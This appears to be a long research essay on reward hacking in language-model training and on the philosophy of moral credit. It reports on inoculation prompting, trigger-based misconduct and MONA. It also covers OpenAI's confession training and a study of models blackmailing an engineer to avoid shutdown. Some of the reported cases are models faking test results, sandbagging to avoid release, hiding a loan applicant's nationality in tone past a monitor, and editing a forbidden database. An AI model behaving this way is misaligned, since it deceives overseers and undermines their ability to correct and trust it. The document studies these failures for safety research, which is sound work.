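Recontextualization does worse than ordinary training when the reward is already accurate. In a test with a lie detector that caught 95 percent of lies, the model deceived users in 11.2 percent of its responses before training. Ordinary training lowered this to 4.4 percent, and recontextualization to 6 percent. The average reward, counting deceptive responses as zero, was 1.90 with ordinary training and 1.71 with recontextualization, about 10 percent lower. Models trained with recontextualization also sometimes became slightly worse at following instructions. This makes sense because a model trained to give honest answers after "lie to the user" is learning to ignore part of its prompt.

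An early success with a weaker lie detector was misleading. Swapping the prompts changed the probability of each response so much that the training algorithm skipped many updates. Random prompts worked about as well as permissive ones, so the improvement probably came from the skipped updates. The same problem may have affected the comparison with the accurate detector. Deception is not one of the paper's four main results.

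### Permission, surprise or a missing cue

The simplest explanation of inoculation is that permission changes what the cheating means. Rewarding a program that exits before its tests run would reinforce ignoring instructions if the prompt forbade the trick, but following them if the prompt invited it, even though the program is the same. Whether a shortcut is unintended would then depend partly on the instructions, as it did for the airline agent that stopped changing tickets after Anthropic rewrote the policy.

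But some prompts work without giving permission. Tan and colleagues trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which normally makes them misbehave on unrelated questions. Telling the model "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this misbehaviour. That prompt makes insecure code more expected without making it acceptable, which fits the surprise explanation better.

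A team in Anthropic's fellows programme also developed the technique. In a discussion of that team's post, *Inoculation prompting*, one researcher wrote that they had started with the permission theory but no longer believed it. The researcher now thinks that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data does, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating character.

Jose and Stastny's study also counts against a simple version of the permission theory. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model described hacking favourably, defended this view when challenged and approved more of its own cheating. Yet when it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. A model can therefore say that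 cheating is acceptable and still misbehave more after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and bad behaviour.

A third explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees the training prompt. In that case, almost any fixed prompt might work. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested this with irrelevant lines, such as a fact about Venus, in several of the published set-ups. Some of these lines partly or fully suppressed what the model had learned, including habits the researchers wanted to keep. Using thousands of rephrasings instead of one fixed prompt often restored the good habits, but usually some of the bad ones too.

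Riché and Warncke conclude that this effect explains part of inoculation's success in at least some cases, but they couldn't determine how much. The effect can't easily explain all of it, because Tan and colleagues found that neither an irrelevant prompt nor one that resembled the inoculation prompt without mentioning the flaws prevented the wider misconduct in GPT-4.1. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and only one run per condition, which may explain some of the difference in results.

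The prompt's wording may also matter less in reinforcement learning than in imitation training. Alex Mallen, who worked on the fellows' project, notes that its imitation experiments needed very specific prompts, such as one saying that the code should fail on every input except the provided test. General permission was enough in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. This is likely because a model in reinforcement learning produces its own cheats after reading the permission, so the permission has already helped cause them, whereas in imitation training the prompt has to account for cheats that something else produced.

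On all three explanations, the developer's wishes affect the training update only through the text the model sees and the reward. A developer who is happy for a model to exploit a loophole in a practice exercise should therefore say so in the prompt. Otherwise, the model may learn from the reward to cheat whenever it can get away with it.

### Misconduct waiting for a trigger

A model that has learned to misbehave only with permission may later misbehave in response to something that resembles permission, as Dubiński and colleagues found with their models trained on obvious lies. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked the model its name in the same format as the personal questions, 31 percent of its answers identified it as Hitler.

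Training with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost stopped the model from answering as the unexpected character in most runs when the system prompt was empty. When the line was put back in the system prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced many answers from this character. A different inoculation prompt was much safer, and only very similar wording brought the character back.

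In another case, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code for users who had a legitimate reason to ask for it, which was that they needed examples for teaching. It then behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave harmful or hostile answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question included similar language about preparing a class. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, almost never did this.

Marking training prompts with an invented word doesn't stop related prompts from bringing the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up token that no user would type by accident. After training on risky advice, the model still misbehaved more under prompts with related ordinary words, such as one describing it as in quarantine mode. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain why. The prompts that brought the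 behaviour back put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did, although the evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in Qwen models.

A tired programmer might well tell a coding agent that the only thing that matters is getting the tests to pass, which is close to the wording of some inoculation prompts. If the model takes this as permission to cheat when the programmer meant it as encouragement, it will cheat for someone who wanted working code.

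However, most of these failures come from imitation training, often on text written by another model. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own lies, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer caused other misconduct. The exact training prompt still did, in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's text. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own responses, so its risk may be nearer the lower figure. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation may be worthwhile, because it often removes misconduct under ordinary prompts. A developer who uses it should test the model with permissive prompts as well as neutral ones.

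### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Changing the instructions can limit what a model learns from bad behaviour. A related question is whether a model learns more from good behaviour if it also learns the reasons for it. Anthropic investigated this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model turned down an unethical way to achieve its goal. The responses came from thousands of generated scenarios similar to the three used for testing, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The training had surprisingly little effect on the model's behaviour in those tests.

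They then generated new responses with a system prompt about values such as honesty and openness, and deleted that prompt before training. The model again declined the unethical option, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations instead of ignoring the temptation. A third dataset moved the dilemma from the model to the user, who asked Claude for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

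| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, unethical option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Of these results, the drop from 15 to 3 percent comes closest to isolating the effect of reasons, because the model declined the unethical option in both datasets. The responses may still have differed in what the model did instead. In an example with ethical reasoning, it planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels, which is better conduct as well as a better explanation. Kutasov and colleagues had also turned off the model's private thinking, so the reasoning was part of the visible response. That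 reasoning may not match the computation behind the choice.

The advice dataset's effect also depended heavily on the quality of its answers. Another copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and act. Without this final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, hardly lower than with no training.

Training on test-like scenarios and training on advice differed most in separate audits, in which an automated system looked for misconduct in a broader range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that the test-like training improved test scores without reducing misconduct in the audits. The model trained on advice did best in the audits, although it had seen far less data and no examples in which it faced the dilemma itself. A developer who trained on test-like cases would therefore have made the model little safer,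 and the test would no longer have been a useful warning of misconduct.

Training on documents also generalised. In one experiment, texts about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In another, constitution documents improved results on a lighter version of the audit, and the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

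An appendix describes a prompt that tells the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Placing it before well-behaved responses during training reduced misconduct further, presumably because the model was learning to behave well despite the instruction. This prompt connects the work with recontextualization.

Documents worked for Kutasov and colleagues but backfired for Jose and Stastny. One difference is that Jose and Stastny were trying to break a link between cheating and bad character, which the model had probably learned from ordinary text. When they instead used documents to create a new link, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, training the model to cheat made it favour that kind of moral reasoning. The constitution documents likewise gave Claude new information about its own character, without requiring it to regard cheating as good.

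The later training also differed, because Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Jose and Stastny's tasks rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in tasks that encourage it, so a developer using those methods would still have to fix the rewards.

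## Two proposals: paying for approved steps, and paying separately for honest reports

A developer who can't find every fault in a reward can still change how it is applied. Researchers at Google DeepMind propose crediting each step only for its immediate reward and for how useful it looks to an overseer, the person or system that scores the model. OpenAI has tried keeping the reward for the answer unchanged and adding a separate reward for honestly reporting how well the model followed its instructions.

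### Credit for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address cheating that takes more than one step, where an early step makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such preparation because it chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because it drops the later rewards. In their place it adds the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of success:

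reward now + approval now.

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. A model can still learn a long plan this way, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer.

Under process rewards like DeepSeek's, a step that sets up a cheat still earns reward when the cheat succeeds, because each step's credit includes the scores of later steps as well as its own.

### The camera and the two boxes

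In one of the paper's tests, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

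Suppose the intended route takes 6 moves and the cheat takes 15. The intended route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the cheat earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favours the cheat.

Under MONA, the approval for a move is the reward still to come if the agent finishes the job as intended. A move towards the goal leaves 5 more moves, so its approval is 0.95 and its total, after subtracting 0.01 for the move itself, is 0.94. A move towards blocking the camera might leave 7 more moves, for a total of 0.93 − 0.01 = 0.92. The blocking move therefore scores lower, and the overseer doesn't need to know about the camera trick.

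Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from data that DeepMind released.

| Training | Cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

When Farquhar and colleagues started with a policy that always cheated, MONA training replaced the cheat with the intended behaviour, so MONA succeeded not only because the policy never tried the cheat.

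However, the researchers had calculated the approval from a policy that already did the job correctly. The result shows that MONA can learn when the approval is excellent, but not that people can give approval that good. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent did the job less reliably. Letting it optimise over several moves instead of one helped, but with too many moves it cheated again.

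Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One small model predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted how likely it was to lead to the cheat. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent never cheated, but it did the job only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for hundreds of times less than in the original experiment and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

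### Nationality hidden in a loan summary

In a second test, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers wanted the model to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

They also built the data so that a model that ignored nationality would earn less reward. Nationality always matched the decision that earned the reward, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 percent of the time. A matching decision earned +1 and any other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

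The model scored about 0.4 with MONA and well above that with ordinary training. Neither model's summaries mentioned nationality, but the ordinarily trained model had learned to convey it through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it wrote that a Welsh teacher had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and that an English teacher had "very little disposable income". When the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

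Both models received the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the summary with the reward for the decision, so a slanted summary became more likely whenever it led to a rewarded decision. The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone.

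Approval must not depend on results. When the researchers had a separate, fixed model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as approval, the slanted summaries returned. Forecasts can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would do, traders might notice the hidden hint and forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the slant without knowing it was there.

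### What has to favour the good step

In the third experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list, and its code generally did better on hidden tests.

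In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests. The reward was for correct tests, and a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that MONA gives the model no additional incentive to write trivial tests. He also thought that the language model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions were to check correctness.

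This answer shows how much MONA depends on the overseer. MONA removes the reward for preparing a cheat, but if the overseer rates a good step and a bad one equally, only the model's existing habits make it more likely to choose the good one. MONA also doesn't prevent a cheat that fits into one step. For example, the model could still special-case each test, which the researchers discouraged with a separate penalty for long programs.

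### The price of approval

Suppose an unusual step would raise the chance of success from 50 to 80 percent, but the overseer can't see why and estimates it at 40 percent. With enough attempts, ordinary training would credit the step with the extra 30 points. MONA uses the overseer's estimate, which puts the step 10 points below the usual one, so training discourages it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA.

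They reply that people won't always be able to tell a discovery from an exploit. Giving up a strange but successful strategy has no benefit in Go, but it gives some protection where the reward may be wrong. They propose MONA for much more capable systems, not for current ones, whose cheating they think developers can still detect and correct.

They also argue that MONA can surpass its overseer. Suppose the approval for each step is the reward an expert would expect to earn by taking over afterwards. They prove that if training finds the best action under this score, the resulting policy earns at least as much, on average, as the expert would. The policy gains by choosing the highest-scoring step each time, even where the expert would have chosen another. As an example, Lindner said he often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

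Filan doubted that Move 37 was a good example of what MONA would lose. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he saw it, so a top player might not have given it low approval. Some of the openings that Go programs discovered are a better example, because their merits become clear only about ten moves later. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur to find out how far it could surpass that player. Lindner liked the idea, which would directly measure how much performance MONA gives up. He also said that his team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings but hadn't managed to. The case that MONA gives up little performance therefore rests mainly on the argument that judging is easier than inventing.

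### Cutting one causal route

MONA denies a step credit for everything that happens later. An earlier method denies it credit only for effects that travel by a forbidden route. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, illustrate it with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. The agent's action can affect its reward by two causal routes:

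- action → path taken → reward
- action → person's position → reward

The designer allows the agent's action to affect the reward only through the path the agent takes. To score an action, the program calculates the reward as if the person were where they would have been under some default action, such as leaving them alone. An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, pushing doesn't increase the reward, because the program calculates it as if the person were still on the short path, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

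If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will use the short path. The researchers tested a version that acted at random 10 percent of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. The method removes the incentive to push the person in, but doesn't stop the agent from taking the short path once the person has fallen.

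It doesn't prevent side effects either. In a simulated recommendation system, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. When the researchers removed the credit for changing users' preferences, the preferences still drifted, but more slowly and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

The designer has to name the protected part of the world in advance and estimate what would have happened to it otherwise. Over several steps, the designer generally can't get that estimate from experiments alone and needs a simulation or a rough rule, such as assuming that nothing changes. The fusion researchers whose controller strained the wrong coils couldn't have used this method the first time, because nobody had thought to protect those coils. MONA needs an overseer who can judge every step, but it doesn't need a list of protected things.

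### A second reward for telling the truth

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that lets the model keep whatever reward its answer received. After answering, the model gets another message requesting a report, called a confession. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

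A separate reward model scores only the report, for completeness and accuracy. Its score affects only the training of the report, and nothing the model admits can lower the reward for its answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained from the offence.

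They use an example to explain why admitting to cheating should earn more reward than denying it. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more on average than trying to solve the problem. The judge of confessions might be just as easy to fool, accepting a false denial half the time. But a model that has cheated can point to the trick, which is easy to check. If the judge accepts true admissions 90 percent of the time, admitting earns an average reward of 0.9, and denying earns 0.5.

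Separating the two rewards makes confessing the higher-reward choice here. If a model that cheated lost its answer reward by admitting it, its expected total would be 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 for confessing and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for denying, so denial would earn more. With separate rewards, the model keeps its answer reward when it confesses, and its expected total is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

### How often the model confessed

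OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of misconduct it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22 percent if the model misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, and about 7 percent if it misbehaved in 60 percent.

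In a more demanding experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The tasks asked for sentences of exact lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not the sentence was that long. The judge accepted these labels, so the trained model's apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Yet its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure. Apparently, the judge could confirm a miscount when a confession pointed it out, even though it couldn't reliably check a whole answer.

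This is good evidence that a weak judge can support honest reports when the fault is easy to demonstrate, but weaker evidence when it is hard to demonstrate. If a long proof contains a subtle gap, checking the claim "I followed every instruction" may be as hard as checking the proof. Honesty earns more reward only while the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials, and a more capable model might write denials that few judges could refute.

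According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The method will therefore probably miss many correct answers that rest on unsound arguments, because a model that overlooked a gap while writing an argument is likely to overlook it again in the report.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the instructions gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose by saying that a high score would prevent its release. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had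 done so to avoid a high score. When the model's motive is in doubt, that is the information a developer most needs.

The format also limits what a report can reveal. Barak and colleagues write that a model might respond honestly to the questions developers ask, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". They also gave confessions to a monitor looking for the influence of hints and biases. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's chain of thought, although these tests were not designed to detect rule-breaking. Unlike reading the chain of thought, confessions still worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning.

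### Paying for reports of faulty tasks

Confession training leaves the reward for cheating in place. A proposal posted on a forum in 2026 would instead give the model a slightly larger reward for reporting that a task can be cheated than for passing it, perhaps 110 percent of the usual amount. The model would explain the trick and submit two nearly identical answers, only one of which uses it. Both answers should fail, so if only the one with the trick passes, the report is probably right. Several judge models would examine the evidence, a person would confirm it, and the developers would then repair the task.

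The obvious danger is false reports. To discourage them, the proposal would mix in tasks that developers believe are secure and penalise a model that reports them too often. If the judges rejected an occasional report, the model would have to attempt the task again without the option to report it. The proposal would also include tasks with known flaws and punish any model that exploited them.

The bonus may be too small. If a trick always works and nobody catches it, cheating earns a reward of 1. A report worth 1.1 earns more on average only if the judges accept it more than 91 percent of the time. At 80 percent acceptance, the reward for an accepted report would have to exceed 1.25. Punishing detected cheats would lower these thresholds. The scheme also rewards a model for becoming skilled at finding loopholes, and someone could later misuse that skill. Nobody had tested the scheme when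 its author posted it.

### The forbidden database edit

The four methods would respond differently when a model gets a good result by forbidden means, as when the support agent discussed earlier corrects a customer's account by editing the live database against its instructions.

| Method | What the overseer must be able to do | Effect on the forbidden edit |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Judge each step without seeing how it turns out | Preparing for the edit earns only approval, but the edit itself can still earn the reward |
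| Path-specific objective | Name the database in advance and estimate what would have happened without the edit | Correcting the account this way earns nothing |
| Confession | Check an admission | The edit keeps its full reward, and an honest report earns another |
| Reward for reporting flaws | Confirm that the task rewards a forbidden route | Reporting the flaw can earn more than making the edit |

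MONA is weak here because the edit is a single step. If the agent first gave itself access to the database, that step would get no credit for the later reward. But the edit corrects the account at once, so the reward arrives immediately. To discourage the edit, the overseer would have to recognise it as forbidden and disapprove strongly enough to outweigh the reward.

Confession does less to prevent the edit but requires less work from the overseer, who only needs to check what the agent admits. It is also less likely to discourage unexpected solutions. The airline agent that upgraded a customer's ticket to change the flight could have listed the upgrade as a judgement call, and the airline could then have decided whether to allow it. Under MONA, an overseer who found the upgrade odd would have discouraged it before learning whether the airline objected.

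It is safer to use the agent's confessions to find out which rules the grader ignores, then correct the grader before the next round of training, than to combine the approaches by withholding credit from any edit the agent confesses to. Suppose the agent makes ten forbidden edits and confesses to nine. If the developer leaves those nine out of the update, training will strengthen only the one that the agent concealed or didn't recognise as forbidden. Repeated many times, this could produce an agent that doesn't report most of its remaining violations.

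## The honest grocer and the lucky archer: when a success earns credit

Confessions and step-by-step approval change what training does with a success, whereas philosophers have mostly asked whether the agent deserves credit for it. The standard example comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A prudent merchant, whom later writers usually call a grocer or shopkeeper, charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because it is good for business. Kant agrees that the merchant does what duty requires, but gives him no moral credit for it.

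The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, defines moral worth as the extent to which an agent deserves praise or blame for an act. She distinguishes it from moral desirability, which is how good or bad the act is. Suppose two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant advised it. The gifts are equally desirable, but the compassionate donor deserves more praise. Even someone who judges acts entirely by their results can accept this. An outcome reward measures something like desirability, so it would be the same for both donors.

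### Acting because it is right, or for what makes it right

Barbara Herman gave an influential modern version of Kant's view in a 1981 paper. Pomona College's *What is the Motive of Duty?* (2023), a set of course notes on the paper, explains that she thinks an act has moral worth only if the agent did it out of an interest in acting rightly. Kindness isn't enough, because a kind person who sees someone struggling with a heavy box will want to help even if the box is full of art stolen from a museum. Sympathy for a customer, which the airline agent seemed to show, has the same weakness. Herman does allow other motives alongside duty. Duty can work in the background, stopping people from doing what they want when it would be wrong.

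Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, adds that the agent must know the act is right. Neil Sinhababu disputes this in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*. He imagines two people who text a rabbi with moral questions. The first hears back from the rabbi, and the second from a thief who has the rabbi's phone and happens to give the answer the rabbi would have given. The second person doesn't know what is right, but seems to deserve just as much credit for acting on the answer. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, finds the example unconvincing.

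Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold instead that a praiseworthy agent acts for the reasons that make the act right, whether or not the agent thinks of them as moral. Arpaly's best-known case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that this is stealing and that he ought to turn Jim in, but he can't bring himself to do it. On Arpaly's reading, Huck helps because he has come to see Jim as a person, so he deserves praise even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

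Arpaly also describes Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing people is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Arpaly gives him no credit despite this motive, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

Herman's and Sliwa's accounts are hard to apply to a learned policy because both require a concern for rightness, and Sliwa's also requires moral knowledge. A language model can write that an act is right, but that statement may have little effect on what it does. Arpaly's account is easier to apply because it depends on which features of the situation the agent responds to. A developer can partly test this by changing one feature at a time. In the shirt problem, a model that divides by 0.8 is responding to what makes $50 the right answer,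 so its answer will change correctly if the sale price changes. The reasons here are mathematical rather than moral, but the test is similar.

Acting for the feature that makes an act right may not be enough to earn credit. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, imagines Jack, a surgeon who treats a stranger's snake bite because he is fascinated by draining venom from wounds. Jack clearly earns no moral credit. Singh then supposes that Jack is fascinated by saving lives instead, but still doesn't regard it as morally important. Jack now acts for the feature that makes the act right, but Singh thinks his interest still coincides with morality by accident. A policy trained to raise other people's welfare could be in the same position. Arpaly's account might credit it, while Singh's would require it to treat welfare as a moral reason.

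### A profit motive that always works

One explanation of why the grocer earns no credit is that he would cheat if cheating paid. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) gives a similar example of a professor who grants extensions during a pandemic to get good student evaluations. In other circumstances, the same motive would lead her to inflate grades or cancel classes unnecessarily.

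Arpaly thinks unreliability can't be the whole explanation. She imagines a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right acts. The grocer there will never cheat anyone, but his fairness still seems accidental. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel. The reader's reason for choosing the book has nothing to do with its quality, just as the grocer's reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with why they are right. Singh agrees that a self-interested shopkeeper would earn no credit even if he were extremely reliable.

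A model that had memorised the answer to every problem it would ever be given would be in much the same position. Its answers would always be right, but it wouldn't give them for the reasons that make them right. If Arpaly's argument carries over to mathematics, such a model would deserve no credit for solving the problems.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

Herman's objection to kindness relies on what a kind person would do in a situation that may never arise. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, asks whether what a person would do in such situations should affect credit at all. Many philosophers want to say both that a praiseworthy act is never right by accident and that credit depends only on the motives that actually produced the act. Isserow argues that these claims conflict if "not by accident" means the agent would also have acted rightly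 in other circumstances.

Isserow imagines jumping into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. A bystander says she deserves no praise because she wouldn't have jumped in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane. That may be true, but it seems irrelevant. If the bystander says instead that she wouldn't have jumped in with nobody watching, that seems to matter a great deal. Isserow's explanation is that what she would have done without an audience matters only as evidence of her actual motive. It suggests that she wanted acclaim and that the value of the dog's life didn't motivate her.

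Isserow proposes that credit requires acting competently out of concern either for rightness or for the features that make an act right. Acting competently means having justified beliefs about what one is doing. Suppose Cara wants to do her duty but has no idea whether it includes giving to famine relief, so she flips a coin. She gets no credit if she happens to choose correctly. John saves a drowning child while only slightly more confident than not that he is morally required to. Because he doesn't know that he is required to, he gets no credit on Sliwa's account, which Isserow finds too harsh.

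Isserow's view suggests two ways to interpret a model's failure on a related problem. Suppose a model gets the original shirt right, but its answer for an $80 shirt is the one the ten-dollar rule would give. That is evidence that it used the rule the first time. Now suppose another model divides correctly for the $40 shirt but would make an arithmetic slip if the price were $37.43. That failure is like the Great Dane case, and the first answer earns no less credit because of it. A developer would care about both failures, because users will ask about shirts at many prices.

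### The archer and the two gusts of wind

Credit for skill applies more easily to a machine than moral praise does. Sosa (2010), in *Knowing Full Well*, observes that we credit a bridge for withstanding a storm if it stood because it was strong and well made, not just because the storm died down in time. We can do this without thinking the bridge is an agent.

Sosa's main example is an archer's shot. The shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose an archer shoots skilfully, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill doesn't explain the hit. Sosa defines knowledge the same way. A belief is accurate if it is true, and it is knowledge if it is true because of the believer's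 competence.

The shirt problem can produce similar cases if the model uses a calculator program that sometimes fails.

| Response | Accurate | Adroit | Apt | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides 40 by 0.8 and gets 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Uses the ten-dollar rule and gets 50 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Divides, but the calculator wrongly returns 45 | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Divides, the calculator returns 45, and a fault in the answer form changes it to 50 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |

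The outcome reward tracks only accuracy. In Sosa's terms, only the response that divided and got 50 without interference deserves credit for being right. But rewarding the response whose two faults cancelled out would do little harm in training, because it would mainly strengthen the decision to divide. An archery coach would likewise want the archer to repeat the shot that the wind blew off course and back. Giving a 1 to the ten-dollar rule and a 0 to the response spoiled by the calculator does more damage. So for training, it often matters more whether a response was adroit than whether it was apt.

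Sosa points out that hunters, unlike archers in a competition, can choose which shots to take. A hunter may shoot well at a target that wasn't worth the risk, or show good judgement by not shooting. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives no credit for this kind of judgement. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing earns more on average than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent.

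### Good coffee from an unreliable machine

Many philosophers have held that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, a view called reliabilism. Linda Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), objects that the view can't explain why knowledge is better than a true belief held by luck. If an espresso tastes good, she writes, "it makes no difference if it comes from an unreliable machine". We value a reliable machine because we value espresso, but neither the machine's reliability nor giving it credit makes the coffee any better.

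Zagzebski concludes that knowledge must be related to the knower as an act is to an agent, not as a product is to a machine. A good motive can make an act better, as generosity can make a gift better. She thinks a belief can likewise gain value from the believer's love of truth.

If a policy's answers are products, like the espresso, Zagzebski's argument gives no reason to value a correct answer less because of how the policy got it. An answer of $50 is equally useful to a shopper who wants to know the shirt's original price, whichever method produced it. But people can taste coffee, whereas they often ask a model questions because they can't check the answers themselves. They have to rely on the model's record to decide whether to believe it. Her argument leaves out this use of reliability because it starts with a cup we already know is good.

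In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) defend reliabilism by arguing that a reliable source makes future true beliefs more likely. Suppose one coffee machine makes a good cup nine times out of ten and another three times out of ten, and both made a good cup today. Today's cups are equally good, but of the next ten cups from each machine, we can expect nine good ones from the first and three from the second.

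According to *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*, a later defence, the reply depends on four empirical assumptions that Goldman and Olsson say hold "normally". Similar problems must come up again, and the person must still have the method, use it again and find that it works. Critics object that reliability is then only a sign of good things to come and doesn't make today's belief any better. That is a serious objection to a theory of why knowledge is valuable, but a developer deciding on a reward can accept it.

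### Looking back and looking forward

On accounts of desert, the credit for a past act depends on facts about that act, such as whether the grocer was honest or whether skill explained the archer's hit. A training update can't change the act it rewards, only what the policy is likely to do afterwards. Of the accounts discussed here, Goldman and Olsson's reply therefore comes closest to the developer's question. But a good cup of coffee doesn't change the machine that made it, whereas rewarding a response changes the policy.

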